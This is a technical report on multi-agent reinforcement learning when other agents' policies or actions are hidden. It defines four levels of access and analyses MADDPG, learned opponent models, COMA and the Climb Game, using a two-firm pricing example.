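# Decentralised training in multi-agent reinforcement learning when other agents' actions and policies are hidden

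## What each agent may see while it learns

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes something, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The reward for an action depends on both the environment and what the other agents do, and those agents are usually learning as well. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) lists charging electric vehicles and patrolling Los Angeles airport among the applications of multi-agent systems.

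Agents vary widely in how much they can find out about each other while they learn. An engineer who trains ten robots in a simulator can inspect the policies of all ten, whereas a firm whose pricing program competes with a rival's may be able to see the rival's prices but not the policy that sets them.

In one example, two firms sell the same product in one town. Every morning, each firm's program reads its own stock and recent sales, then sets a high or low price. Every evening, it records a profit that depends on both prices. The firms may post their prices in the window or quote them privately to each customer.

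### The game and its vocabulary

The usual model is a partially observable Markov game. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017), a game for $N$ agents has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations. At each step, agent $i$ receives a private observation $o_i$ of the state $s$ and picks an action $a_i$. The state and the joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_N)$ determine the probabilities of the next state, and agent $i$ receives its own reward $r_i$. For the two firms, the state contains both stocks and the demand in the town, firm 1's observation contains only its own books, and the joint action is the pair of prices.

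Agents' rewards may coincide, as in a team, or conflict, as between rivals. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call any other agent an "opponent", friendly or not. This report does the same, and also uses "teammate" for agents that share a goal.

An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action after the history $h_i$ of the agent's own observations and actions. Many algorithms shorten the history to the latest observation. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory. In *NashDreamer*, a study of two-player games with private information, Holeček and Lisý (2026) distinguish a player's record from the true course of the game. The true course contains every state and joint action, and no player observes it directly. A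 player cannot tell apart two courses that leave it with the same record, so its policy has to treat them alike. For example, a seller's books can be identical whether rain or a rival's secret discount caused a slow day.

Agents try to maximise their return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{i,t+k}.$$

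The action-value function $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ is the return that agent $i$ can expect if it takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$ and all agents follow their policies from then on. An agent could simply learn $Q$ and pick the action with the highest value, which is what the classic algorithm Q-learning does. The other large family of methods adjusts the policy directly. If $\theta_i$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J$ for its expected return, the policy gradient is

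$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \,\right].$$

The second factor is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and the first factor weights that change by the action's return. Averaged over many steps, the update shifts probability towards actions with high returns.

Nobody hands the learner the true $Q$. The simplest method, REINFORCE, puts the return that actually followed in its place, which is correct on average but noisy. An actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value, and uses the estimate to change the policy, which then goes by the name of actor. The critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next:

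$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(\text{next history}, \text{next action}).$$

Only the actor is needed after training, so a designer can give the critic information that the actor will never have.

Many methods also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the learner can reuse. Learning from this data is off-policy, because earlier versions of the policies produced it. On-policy methods use only data from the current policies, so the next action recorded for an agent is a fair sample of its present behaviour and can be used to compute the target $y$. A replayed action may not reflect that behaviour, so an off-policy target ideally uses the action the agent would take now.

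Old data can mislead an agent because the other agents change. Suppose a high price earns firm 1 10 if its rival also prices high and 2 if the rival prices low, while a low price earns it 8 and 5 in the same two cases. If the rival prices high nine days in ten, firm 1 earns an average of 9.2 from a high price and 7.7 from a low one. The rival then learns to price high only two days in ten. Now a high price earns firm 1 an average of 3.6 and a low price 5.6, so the low price is the better choice, although the town and its customers have not changed.

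From one agent's point of view, the environment keeps changing as the other agents learn, a problem called non-stationarity. The agents can end up adapting to each other in a cycle. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors. If one player favours paper, its opponent learns to favour scissors, and the first player then adapts in turn. The problem disappears if the opponents keep their policies fixed, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that ordinary single-agent algorithms are then sufficient.

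Formally, the probability of the next state given one agent's own action depends on everybody's policies. Lowe and colleagues write this as

$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) \neq P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1', \dots, \pi_N')$$

when some policy has changed from $\pi_j$ to $\pi_j'$. Once all the actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ stand on the left of the policies, the inequality becomes an equality. Firm 1's four profits stay at 10, 2, 8 and 5 however the rival behaves, provided that firm 1 files each day's profit under both prices.

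That repair covers only the immediate effect of an action. The long-run value $Q$ also depends on what the rival will do on later days, which cannot be determined from yesterday's price list. An agent that sees an opponent's action can explain what has just happened, but it needs the opponent's policy to work out what the opponent would do next, including in situations that have not yet come up.

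### Three ways of training

Amato sorts the methods of the field by where information from all the agents comes together.

Under centralised training and execution, a single controller receives every agent's history and chooses every agent's action, both during and after training. If the two firms merged, for example, head office could set both prices. The controller is in effect one large agent, so any single-agent method applies, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two firms with two prices each have four joint actions, while ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million. Some systems still use this approach, such as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and controls all its units from one central agent. The arrangement seldom makes sense outside teams, because a common controller implies coordination.

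Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common arrangement. During a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm receives the histories and actions of all the agents. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone. A centralised critic, which takes other agents' actions and usually their observations as input, fits this scheme well because it is needed only during training.

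The term CTDE covers a wide range of requirements, however. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, knows of no formal definition and counts as centralised anything that is unavailable at execution, from a joint value estimate to the other agents' policies and network parameters. One CTDE algorithm may need only a log of every agent's actions, while another, such as Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG, needs to query every agent's current policy.

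Under decentralised training and execution, each agent and the algorithm that trains it have only that agent's observations, actions and rewards. Its critic is a decentralised critic, with the agent's own observations and actions as input. The plainest version runs a single-agent algorithm on each agent and ignores the existence of the rest. (Whether a critic with wider input is also a better critic is a separate question from whether the learner can obtain that input.)

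Papers define decentralised training differently. *MATES* (2026) defines it as training in which neither actors nor critics receive the global state or the joint action, but its agents share one set of network parameters. Amato would not call that strictly decentralised, since agents that share a network during training could not learn separately in the field. The stricter definition is the useful one for studying hidden policies, because an agent that shares its parameters with the others has a copy of their policies, whatever its critic takes as input. "Fully decentralised" is also ambiguous. Some papers apply it to agents that exchange messages with their neighbours, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies separately as decentralised learning with networked agents.

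Even in the strict version, many decentralised algorithms implicitly assume concurrent learning, as Amato points out. This means that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on data from the same steps. A laboratory can arrange this for teammates it builds itself, but two competing firms have no reason to do so.

### Four levels of access

The three ways of training describe how a designer organises the learning, but they do not specify exactly what the learner can find out about somebody else's agent. A finer scale helps with that, and it has precedents. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranks seven assumptions about local knowledge by strength, from an agent that observes only the reward of its own chosen action to one that knows the game's equilibrium in advance. Observing the others' chosen actions is two steps below knowing their exact policies.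 *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (Xu, Bi and Chang, 2026) treats observed and unobserved actions as separate problems, and independently varies whether the players receive a common reward.

For comparing critics, four levels are enough.

| Level | What the learner can get about another agent | What its critic can take as input | Where this arises |
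|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy itself, to query at will, together with full records | Everyone's observations and actions, including the actions that current policies would choose | One owner with a simulator |
| 2 | Records of observations and actions; the policy is hidden | Everyone's recorded observations and actions | Pooled logs; training alongside unfamiliar partners |
| 3 | Executed actions only | Own observations, own action, the others' actions | Rival owners whose moves are public |
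| 4 | Nothing direct | Own observations and own action | Learning after deployment, when the others' moves are private |

At every level the learner also has its own rewards, which enter through the target $y$.

The policies can be queried (level 1) when one party owns all the agents. A consultant who writes both pricing programs and runs them against each other can stop the simulation at any point and check what either would charge. Lowe and colleagues consider access to the policies "not a particularly restrictive assumption" for agents trained in simulation, where the information is often available. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* says that in most cases exact policies are available only in simulation.

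With records but no policies (level 2), the learner has a log of what the other agent observed and then did. The two firms would be in this position if both uploaded their stock figures and prices to a common sales platform but kept their programs private. The critic can take the same kinds of recorded input as before, but the learner can no longer query the other agent's policy for an action that is not in the log. A learner with a replay buffer needs such actions when it computes $y$ from old data. It can try to estimate them with an opponent model, a learned predictor of the other agent's behaviour. Lowe and colleagues describe one that learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded observations.

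A partner's policy may also be hidden because the partner is unfamiliar. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that mix controlled agents, whose policies the algorithm trains, with uncontrolled teammates, whose policies are fixed and possibly unknown. Each episode draws a new mixture. After training, the controlled agents have only their own side's information. During training, the designer may be able to log the uncontrolled teammates' observations and actions, and may feed that log to the critic. The level of access can therefore be higher in training than in use, even when the partner's policy cannot be inspected.

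Rival owners more often see only executed actions (level 3). For example, each firm sees the other's price but not the stock report that led to it. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, work in this setting, with opposed goals and private information. Because the learner cannot see the opponent's observation, they remove it from the critic, which becomes $Q(o_i, a_i, a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ is the opponent's action. Their method still assumes that the learner sees the opponent's actions as they happen. Losing the observation matters because a price cut that looks erratic may follow a simple rule about unsold stock. Where every agent sees the full state, as in chess, a log of states and actions contains all the information the opponent had when it acted.

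Finally, the learner may have only its own observations, actions and rewards (level 4). Firms that quote prices privately are in this position. If firm 1's sales fall, it has to guess why. Amato regards level 4 as normal for agents that must learn directly in the world, without a prior centralised phase. That seems right for many robots but too pessimistic for shops that display their prices, since competitors can read them. In a Markov game, an agent perceives the others only through its observation $o_i$, so deployment does not by itself hide their actions. Whether the agent sees them depends on its sensors or on what the market makes public.

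*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a similar setting. Each player observes the current state, its own action and payoff, and the next state, but not the other players' policies, payoff functions or learning rules. Players can learn slightly more than at level 4, because a public state can reveal a hidden action. If the town's newspaper printed both firms' remaining stock each evening, firm 1 could often work out what its rival had charged. In one part of the analysis, the players may also agree beforehand on which joint actions to use when collecting data, and Xu and colleagues likewise let their players agree on a protocol before learning starts. Such an agreement replaces some of the missing observation, since a player who trusts the others to follow the plan knows what they are doing without observing them. Teammates can make this kind of agreement, but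 competitors are unlikely to be able to.

The information is also missing for different reasons. Commercial owners keep policies private because the policy is their product. Adversaries gain from concealment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) proposes a method that, in its basic form, needs the opponent's exact parameters, but acknowledges that in adversarial settings these are typically obscured and the learner has to infer them from behaviour. A stranger or a human partner may have no network to query. Amato notes that designers also train agents separately when there are too many joint histories or joint actions to process, in which case the learner ignores information it could have had.

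## MADDPG: a critic that needs every agent's policy

In 2017, Lowe and colleagues introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), an algorithm that gives each agent its own centralised critic. Several later methods for settings where policies are hidden build on it, including LeMOL, an opponent-modelling method by Davies and colleagues.

Lowe and colleagues wanted one algorithm for both teammates and rivals, and the trained agents had to act only on their own observations. Q-learning does not suit this because a Q-learner picks its action by comparing Q values, so its Q function cannot rely on information that will be missing after training. In an actor-critic method, only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can use that information. Each MADDPG critic learns from its own agent's reward, so the agents can have conflicting goals.

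### The actor's step and the critic's target

MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions such as a price in cents or the force on a wheel. A DDPG policy is deterministic: given an observation $o_i$, it outputs one action $\mu_i(o_i)$ instead of a set of probabilities. The critic is a differentiable network, so it yields a slope as well as a score. It can indicate, for instance, whether a slightly higher price would bring a higher return. The actor follows that slope:

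$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J(\mu_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},a \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i^{\mu}(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer and $\mathbf{x}$ is information about the state, in the simplest case all the agents' observations. The critic receives $\mathbf{x}$, the other agents' recorded actions and the action that agent $i$'s policy would choose now. Its slope with respect to $a_i$ is how the value changes with that action, and the factor $\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)$ turns this slope into a change in the policy's parameters. Everything the formula needs about the other agents is in the buffer. Given a trained critic, firm 1 could take this step using a log of its rival's stock reports and prices, without seeing the rival's program.

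Training the critic takes more. The learner reduces the squared difference between $Q_i^{\mu}(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i^{\mu'}(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N')\big|_{a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j')}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}'$ and $o_j'$ belong to the next step, and $\mu_j'$ is agent $j$'s target policy, a lagged copy of its current policy. Each update moves the copy's parameters 1% of the way towards the current ones, which keeps $y$ from changing abruptly. Lowe and colleagues write $o_j$ instead of $o_j'$, which is evidently a mistake. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning via Action Inference* (Walden, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and the sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use the next observations in the target.

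The terms require different amounts of access to the other agents, on the four-level scale from full access to the policy (level 1) to no direct access (level 4).

| Term | Meaning | What supplies it | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)$ | How agent $i$'s action changes with its parameters | Its own network and observation | Level 4 |
| $r_i$ | Agent $i$'s reward | Its own record | Level 4 |
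| $a_i' = \mu_i'(o_i')$ | Agent $i$'s next action | Its own target policy | Level 4 |
| $a_j$ | What another agent did | A record of actions | Level 3 |
| $\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}'$ | What all agents observed, before and after | A record of observations | Level 2 |
| $a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j')$ | What another agent would do next, under its present target policy | That policy itself | Level 1 |

The method fails at the last row when other agents' policies are hidden. Computing the target requires the action that the rival's current target policy would take in the following day's situation, which no record of past actions contains. A log may well show what the rival did that day, but an older version of its policy produced that action.

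The pricing firms show what a wrong guess costs, with two possible prices to keep the arithmetic short. Firm 1 draws an old day from its buffer on which both firms priced high and it earned 10. Its own policy would price high again on the following day. For that day its target critic gives a value of 100 if the rival prices high too, and 80 if the rival prices low. The rival priced high at the time but has since learned to price low in this situation. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the right guess gives

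$$y = 10 + 0.95 \times 80 = 86,$$

while the outdated guess gives

$$y = 10 + 0.95 \times 100 = 105.$$

If the critic's current estimate is 90, the right target lowers it and the wrong one raises it. The wrong target can also lead the policy to choose the worse price. Suppose a low price on the old day would have been worth $8 + 0.95 \times 88 = 91.6$ because it would have cleared more stock. The low price is then the better choice, but a critic trained on the wrong target assigns a higher value to the high price.

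The error in the target is the discount factor times the gap between the two values, here $0.95 \times 20 = 19$. If the rival's next price made no difference to firm 1, a wrong guess would cause no error. A partly right guess reduces the error. If firm 1 gives the low price a probability of 80% and averages the two values, it gets $y = 10 + 0.95 \times 84 = 89.8$, which still leaves the low price ahead.

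### Why old data stays usable

Lowe and colleagues justify the critic's wide input by arguing that the next state depends on the current state and the joint action, whatever policies produced that action. This matters most for the replay buffer, which held a million steps. The agents in their communication task trained for 25,000 episodes. At 25 steps an episode, the length Walden and colleagues used in a similar task, that makes 625,000 steps, so the buffer would never fill and the agents would still be replaying their earliest, nearly random behaviour at the end of training.

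Much of that data would be misleading for training a critic that receives only its own agent's action. MADDPG needs to give the critic every agent's action so that the stored reward and next state stay valid, and it needs to query the other agents' target policies to bring the rest of the target up to date.

The argument has limits even with full access. It holds for the true state $s$, but the critic may receive only the agents' observations, which can omit information that affects the next step. Papoudakis and colleagues write that each MADDPG agent perceives the environment as stationary. This is right for the transitions but too strong for the values, which change with the other agents' policies. The actor's update also keeps the other agents' actions fixed as recorded, so it partly trains the agent to respond to behaviour they no longer use. This may be why Walden and colleagues got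 better results when they sampled recent steps more often than old ones, although they trained only one run of each variant.

Papoudakis and colleagues describe a partial remedy for decentralised learners that reweights old experience to match the current dynamics. It clearly improved independent Q-learning on a task from the video game StarCraft.

### The chance of a correct step

Lowe and colleagues also argue from noise. An agent's reward varies with everyone's actions, so an agent that considers only its own action sees a great deal of unexplained variation. Their Proposition 1 illustrates the problem with $N$ agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and receive a reward of 1 if all the choices match. If $\hat{\nabla} J$ is the policy gradient estimated from a single round and $\nabla J$ the true one, then

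$$P\big(\langle \hat{\nabla} J, \nabla J \rangle > 0\big) \propto (0.5)^N.$$

The expression in angle brackets is positive when a small step along the estimated gradient would raise the expected reward. The chance of this is one in four with two agents and one in 1,024 with ten.

The statement needs two corrections. First, with the reward as described, the pull towards "all 0" exactly cancels the pull towards "all 1", so the true gradient is zero and no direction is correct. The proof uses a different reward, which the agents receive only if they all choose 1. Second, the formula holds under that reward, but the agents never step in a wrong direction. If any agent chooses 0, the round brings no reward, so the estimated gradient is zero and the agents stay where they are. The chance of learning anything from a round still falls exponentially.

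The proposition is a weak argument for centralised critics because it concerns REINFORCE, which has no critic. In this one-step game, a perfect centralised critic would return the reward for the sampled joint action, so the odds would be the same. Lowe and colleagues offer only an intuition for why the wider input helps, which is that it removes the variation due to the other agents. A later proof shows that the wider input leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The case for MADDPG in 2017 therefore depended mainly on the experiments.

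### Results against independent learners

The experiments use a two-dimensional world of moving agents and fixed landmarks. The main baseline is decentralised DDPG, in which every agent runs the single-agent algorithm on its own data.

In the cooperative communication task, a speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot move. A listener can move and sees three coloured landmarks but does not know which is the target. The speaker has to learn to signal the colour, and the listener has to learn what the signal means. After training, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and in 32.0% with DDPG. The other decentralised methods did worse, from 24.8% for deep Q-learning down to 13.6% for REINFORCE. The DDPG speaker typically repeated one signal, and the listener ignored it and went to the middle of the landmarks.

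Lowe and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was inconsistent. If the speaker sends the right message and the listener walks the wrong way, the speaker loses reward for a correct action. This explanation fits their finding that ordinary policy-gradient methods could learn when the listener only had to name the colour in a single step.

In the predator-prey task, three slower predators chase a faster prey among obstacles. The usual summary of the result is that MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. That comparison changes both sides at once. The full set of pairings is more informative:

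| Touches per episode | DDPG prey | MADDPG prey |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG predators | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| DDPG predators | 9.4 | 10.3 |

Predators trained with the centralised critic made 6.7 more touches against DDPG prey and 0.7 more against MADDPG prey. The second difference is small for an experiment with three random seeds.

MADDPG's advantage also varied in the other tasks. In cooperative navigation, where agents spread out to cover all the landmarks, three MADDPG agents averaged 0.209 collisions per episode and three DDPG agents averaged 0.375. With six agents the figures were 1.366 and 1.585, and the average distances to the landmarks were nearly identical. In a deception task, two agents try to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which one it is. A DDPG adversary found the target in 16.4% of episodes against a MADDPG team and in 38.6% against a DDPG team.

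An agent that trains against particular rivals may also learn to exploit their habits and then fail against others. Lowe and colleagues therefore trained some agents as ensembles, giving each agent several policies and choosing one at random in each episode. In a contest over a landmark, an adversary with three policies held the goal for an average of 8.35 frames against single-policy agents, compared with 7.94 for an adversary with one. The gain is modest, but it is relevant to hidden policies because the rival an agent meets after training may differ from the one whose policy it could query during training.

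All these comparisons are between level 1 and level 4. A MADDPG critic has the other agents' observations, actions and policies, and a DDPG critic has none of these, so the results cannot show which of the three made the difference.

### Replacing the missing policies with learned ones

One further experiment by Lowe and colleagues separates the policies from the rest. Agent $i$ keeps an approximate policy $\hat{\mu}_i^j$ for each other agent $j$ and trains it to reproduce that agent's recorded actions, by minimising

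$$\mathcal{L}(\phi_i^j) = -\mathbb{E}_{o_j, a_j}\left[\log \hat{\mu}_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat{\mu}_i^j)\right].$$

The logarithm rewards the model for giving a high probability to the action that agent $j$ really took. $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training discourages overconfidence. The target then becomes

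$$\hat{y} = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i^{\mu'}\big(\mathbf{x}', \hat{\mu}_i'^1(o_1'), \dots, \mu_i'(o_i'), \dots, \hat{\mu}_i'^N(o_N')\big),$$

with agent $i$'s own policy in its place and a slow-moving copy of the model in the place of every other. Before each critic update, the learner takes the latest samples of agent $j$ from the buffer and improves the model by one gradient step, so that it can follow a policy that is still changing. It passes the whole predicted distribution to the critic instead of drawing one action from it.

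Lowe and colleagues tested this in the communication task with $\lambda = 0.001$. The agents reached the same success rate as with the true policies and took about as long to learn. They did so even though the models were far from perfect. The speaker's model of the listener had a fairly large Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from the listener's true policy. The pricing example suggests why the agents could still succeed, since an error in a prediction matters only where the value depends on that prediction.

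In this task, losing access to the policies barely reduced performance. Most of the gap between 84.0% and 32.0% must come from the others' observations and actions, which the agents still had. However, this is one task with two teammates, and Lowe and colleagues did not repeat the test with rivals, who may change their behaviour because another agent has learned to predict it.

The remedy lowers the requirement from level 1 to level 2. The learner needs $o_j$ and $a_j$ to train the model, $o_j'$ to get a prediction from it, and every agent's observations for the critic. A firm that sees only its rival's prices cannot use this remedy. The number of models also grows quickly with the number of agents, since ten agents that each model the other nine need 90 models.

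In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025), agents see everyone's actions but only their own observations. Each agent $i$ has an actor that outputs its own action and an imagined action for every other agent, and it uses the imagined actions to compute the target. It adjusts them to raise its own critic's value rather than to match what the others did, so they represent what agent $i$ would like its teammates to do. For opponents, the method reverses the sign of this objective, on the assumption that they want to minimise agent $i$'s reward.

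In cooperative navigation, this version's final performance was worse than standard MADDPG's with two or three agents and about the same with four or five, where it also learned faster. The assumption is plausible for teammates with a common reward. It would be wrong to treat two firms that both profit from high prices as opponents in this way, because they are not trying to ruin each other. The experiments can't resolve this, because none of the algorithms, including MADDPG, learned an effective policy in the adversarial task.

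Walden and colleagues address the other kind of missing information, unobserved actions. They train a network in advance to infer every agent's last action from two consecutive observations of one agent, and give the actor these inferred actions as an extra input. Predators with this input learned faster than under plain MADDPG, again in a single run. The critic's target is still computed using every agent's true target policy. Inferring what another agent has just done can compensate for not observing its action, but it does not predict what a hidden policy would do next.

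### COMA: one critic for the whole team

Lowe and colleagues present the need for other agents' policies as part of having a centralised critic. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, 2026) instead attribute this need to the particular critic MADDPG uses. Their counterexample is COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, 2017) developed at the same time as MADDPG.

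COMA is for teams with a common reward, so one critic, which takes the state $s$ and the joint action, serves all the agents. A common reward makes it hard to tell who contributed what. COMA therefore compares the action $a_i$ that agent $i$ took with the average over the actions it might have taken, while the teammates' actions $a_{-i}$ stay as they were:

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q(s, b, a_{-i}).$$

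Here $b$ runs over the agent's possible actions, and $h_i$ is its history. If the agent's action was worth 12 to the team, its only alternative was worth 8, and its policy picks each with probability 1/2, then the average is 10 and the action gets a credit of $+2$. The formula uses agent $i$'s policy and its teammates' recorded actions, but not the teammates' policies.

The critic's target does not need the other agents' policies either, because COMA learns on-policy and can use the next actions in the record. But the agents have to collect new data whenever the policies change. A learner with a recent log of a partner's observations and actions could therefore train such a critic without access to the partner's policy, provided the partner changes slowly.

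Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in, non-learning opponent. With three marines on each side, the better of two versions with decentralised critics won 56%. A version with a centralised critic that received the full state but no actions won 83%, and COMA won 87%. With five flying units on each side, the figures were 57%, 65% and 82%. In the marine battles, most of the improvement came from information about the state, which a critic can use without access to other agents' actions.

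### MADDPG in 2025 and 2026

MADDPG is still used, but it is no longer the leading method. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) trains its agents with it, and *ACPO* (2026) includes it as a baseline for simulated robots whose joints act as separate agents. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (2026) keeps two of the tasks from 2017 but compares its method with two newer algorithms, HATD3 and HASAC. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls HASAC the current state of the art for continuous control with several agents.

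Some recent tests reverse the 2017 result. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) tested teams of 8 or 32 simulated robots that had to find their way around obstacles. On maps with random obstacles, 33.5% of the robots reached their goals with independent DDPG and 4.1% with MADDPG, after equally long training. In a closer look at teams of eight, the figures were 77% and 0%. Pshenitsyn and colleagues suspect that learning becomes unstable because the critic's input grows with every agent and because it is hard to work out which agent earned the reward. Their agents all shared one critic, unlike those in the original MADDPG, but giving each agent its own critic did not help.

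Bolliger and colleagues likewise found that MADDPG learned to navigate effectively only with two or three agents, and that neither larger networks nor other settings changed this. Lowe and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem and suggested a critic that uses information only from nearby agents. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) applies this idea by restricting each critic's input to the $K$ closest agents.

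Not every centralised critic failed in the robot tests. MAPPO, an on-policy method with a centralised critic, brought 83.0% of the robots to their goals, compared with 41.0% for its independent counterpart. The MAPPO and MADDPG critics also need access to different things. In the sample code of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the MAPPO critic takes the global state and learns from the returns that followed, whereas the code for the MADDPG target loops over every agent's target policy. HASAC is closer to MADDPG because its critic depends on each agent's latest policy. Its agents update one after another in random order, and after each update the algorithm samples a new action to guide the next agent.

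## The Climb Game: what a critic loses by not seeing other agents' actions

The MADDPG experiments did not separate the effect of seeing other agents' actions from that of seeing their observations. A one-step game with no observations isolates the effect of actions, because a centralised critic then differs from a decentralised one only in taking the other agents' actions as input.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, made a similar comparison almost twenty years before MADDPG, with Q-learning instead of actors and critics. In their games, two agents choose actions at the same time, receive a common reward and then play again. An independent learner keeps one value for each of its own actions. After each round it moves the value of the action it took towards the reward $r$, with a small step size $\alpha$:

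$$Q(a_i) \leftarrow Q(a_i) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a_i)).$$

A joint-action learner also sees its partner's action, and it keeps one value for each pair of actions. To choose its own action it has to guess the partner's, so it counts how often the partner has played each action, treats the frequencies $\hat{P}(a_j)$ as probabilities and computes an expected value:

$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \hat{P}(a_j)\, Q(a_i, a_j).$$

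The learner uses the counts as a simple opponent model, estimating its partner's hidden policy from the actions the partner executes. Both kinds of learner act almost at random at first and increasingly favour the actions with the highest values.

In the first game, the agents had two actions each and earned 10 if their actions matched and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials both kinds of learner coordinated quickly, and the joint-action learners did only somewhat better. Claus and Boutilier explain that the expected value a joint-action learner computes is roughly the value an independent learner learns directly. The joint-action learner has more information, but its rule for choosing actions hardly uses it.

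A second game had two good pairs of actions worth 10 each, a safe pair worth 2, and a penalty if each agent chose an action from a different good pair. With a penalty of 100, early random play made the good actions look terrible, and the agents almost always ended up with the safe pair. Smaller penalties made the better outcome more likely.

The extra information became useful when Claus and Boutilier changed how the joint-action learners explored. One new rule scored each action by the best reward it could bring, weighted by the chance that the partner would play the matching action. In preliminary tests with a penalty of 10, agents with this rule reached a reward of 10 every time, while the ordinary rule sometimes left them at 2. An independent learner cannot apply the new rule because it has no record of which partner action produced which reward. Agents that considered only the best possible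 reward did badly because they had no way to agree on which of the two good pairs of actions to aim for.

### A good action that looks bad

The third game in the 1998 paper is now called the Climb Game. Each agent has three actions, and both agents receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 1 plays $u_1$ | Agent 1 plays $u_2$ | Agent 1 plays $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays $u_1$** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
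| **Agent 2 plays $u_2$** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays $u_3$** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both play $u_1$. Suppose, however, that agent 2 starts by playing each action a third of the time. Agent 1's actions are then worth

$$Q_1(u_1) = \frac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} = -\frac{19}{3}, \qquad Q_1(u_2) = \frac{-30 + 7 + 0}{3} = -\frac{23}{3}, \qquad Q_1(u_3) = \frac{0 + 6 + 5}{3} = \frac{11}{3}.$$

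Agent 1 shifts towards $u_3$, and so does agent 2, since its three actions are worth $-19/3$, $-17/3$ and $5/3$. If agent 2 divides its other plays evenly between $u_2$ and $u_3$, it has to play $u_1$ about 65% of the time before agent 1 gains more from $u_1$ than from $u_3$. Neither agent therefore has a reason to move to $u_1$ first. This trap is called a shadowed equilibrium, because the partner's current behaviour hides the value of $u_1$.

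The agents in the 1998 experiment first settled on $u_3$ and received a reward of 5. Agent 2 then found that $u_2$ gave a reward of 6 as long as agent 1 kept playing $u_3$. Agent 1 eventually switched to $u_2$ as well, which raised the reward to 7, and they stayed there. For joint-action learners this last switch was slow, because agent 1 had counted so many plays of $u_3$ by agent 2 that it needed a lot of contrary evidence to change its prediction. Two joint actions, both agents playing $u_1$ and both playing $u_2$, are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Claus and Boutilier give conditions on exploration and step sizes under which both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, but it need not be the best one.

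The game is still a standard test. *QSIM* (2026) uses it to check whether an algorithm can escape a local optimum. In *AgentMixer* (2024), most of the algorithms compared got stuck in a local optimum, but two learning rules reached the optimal payoff of 11.

### Why both critics give the same expected gradient

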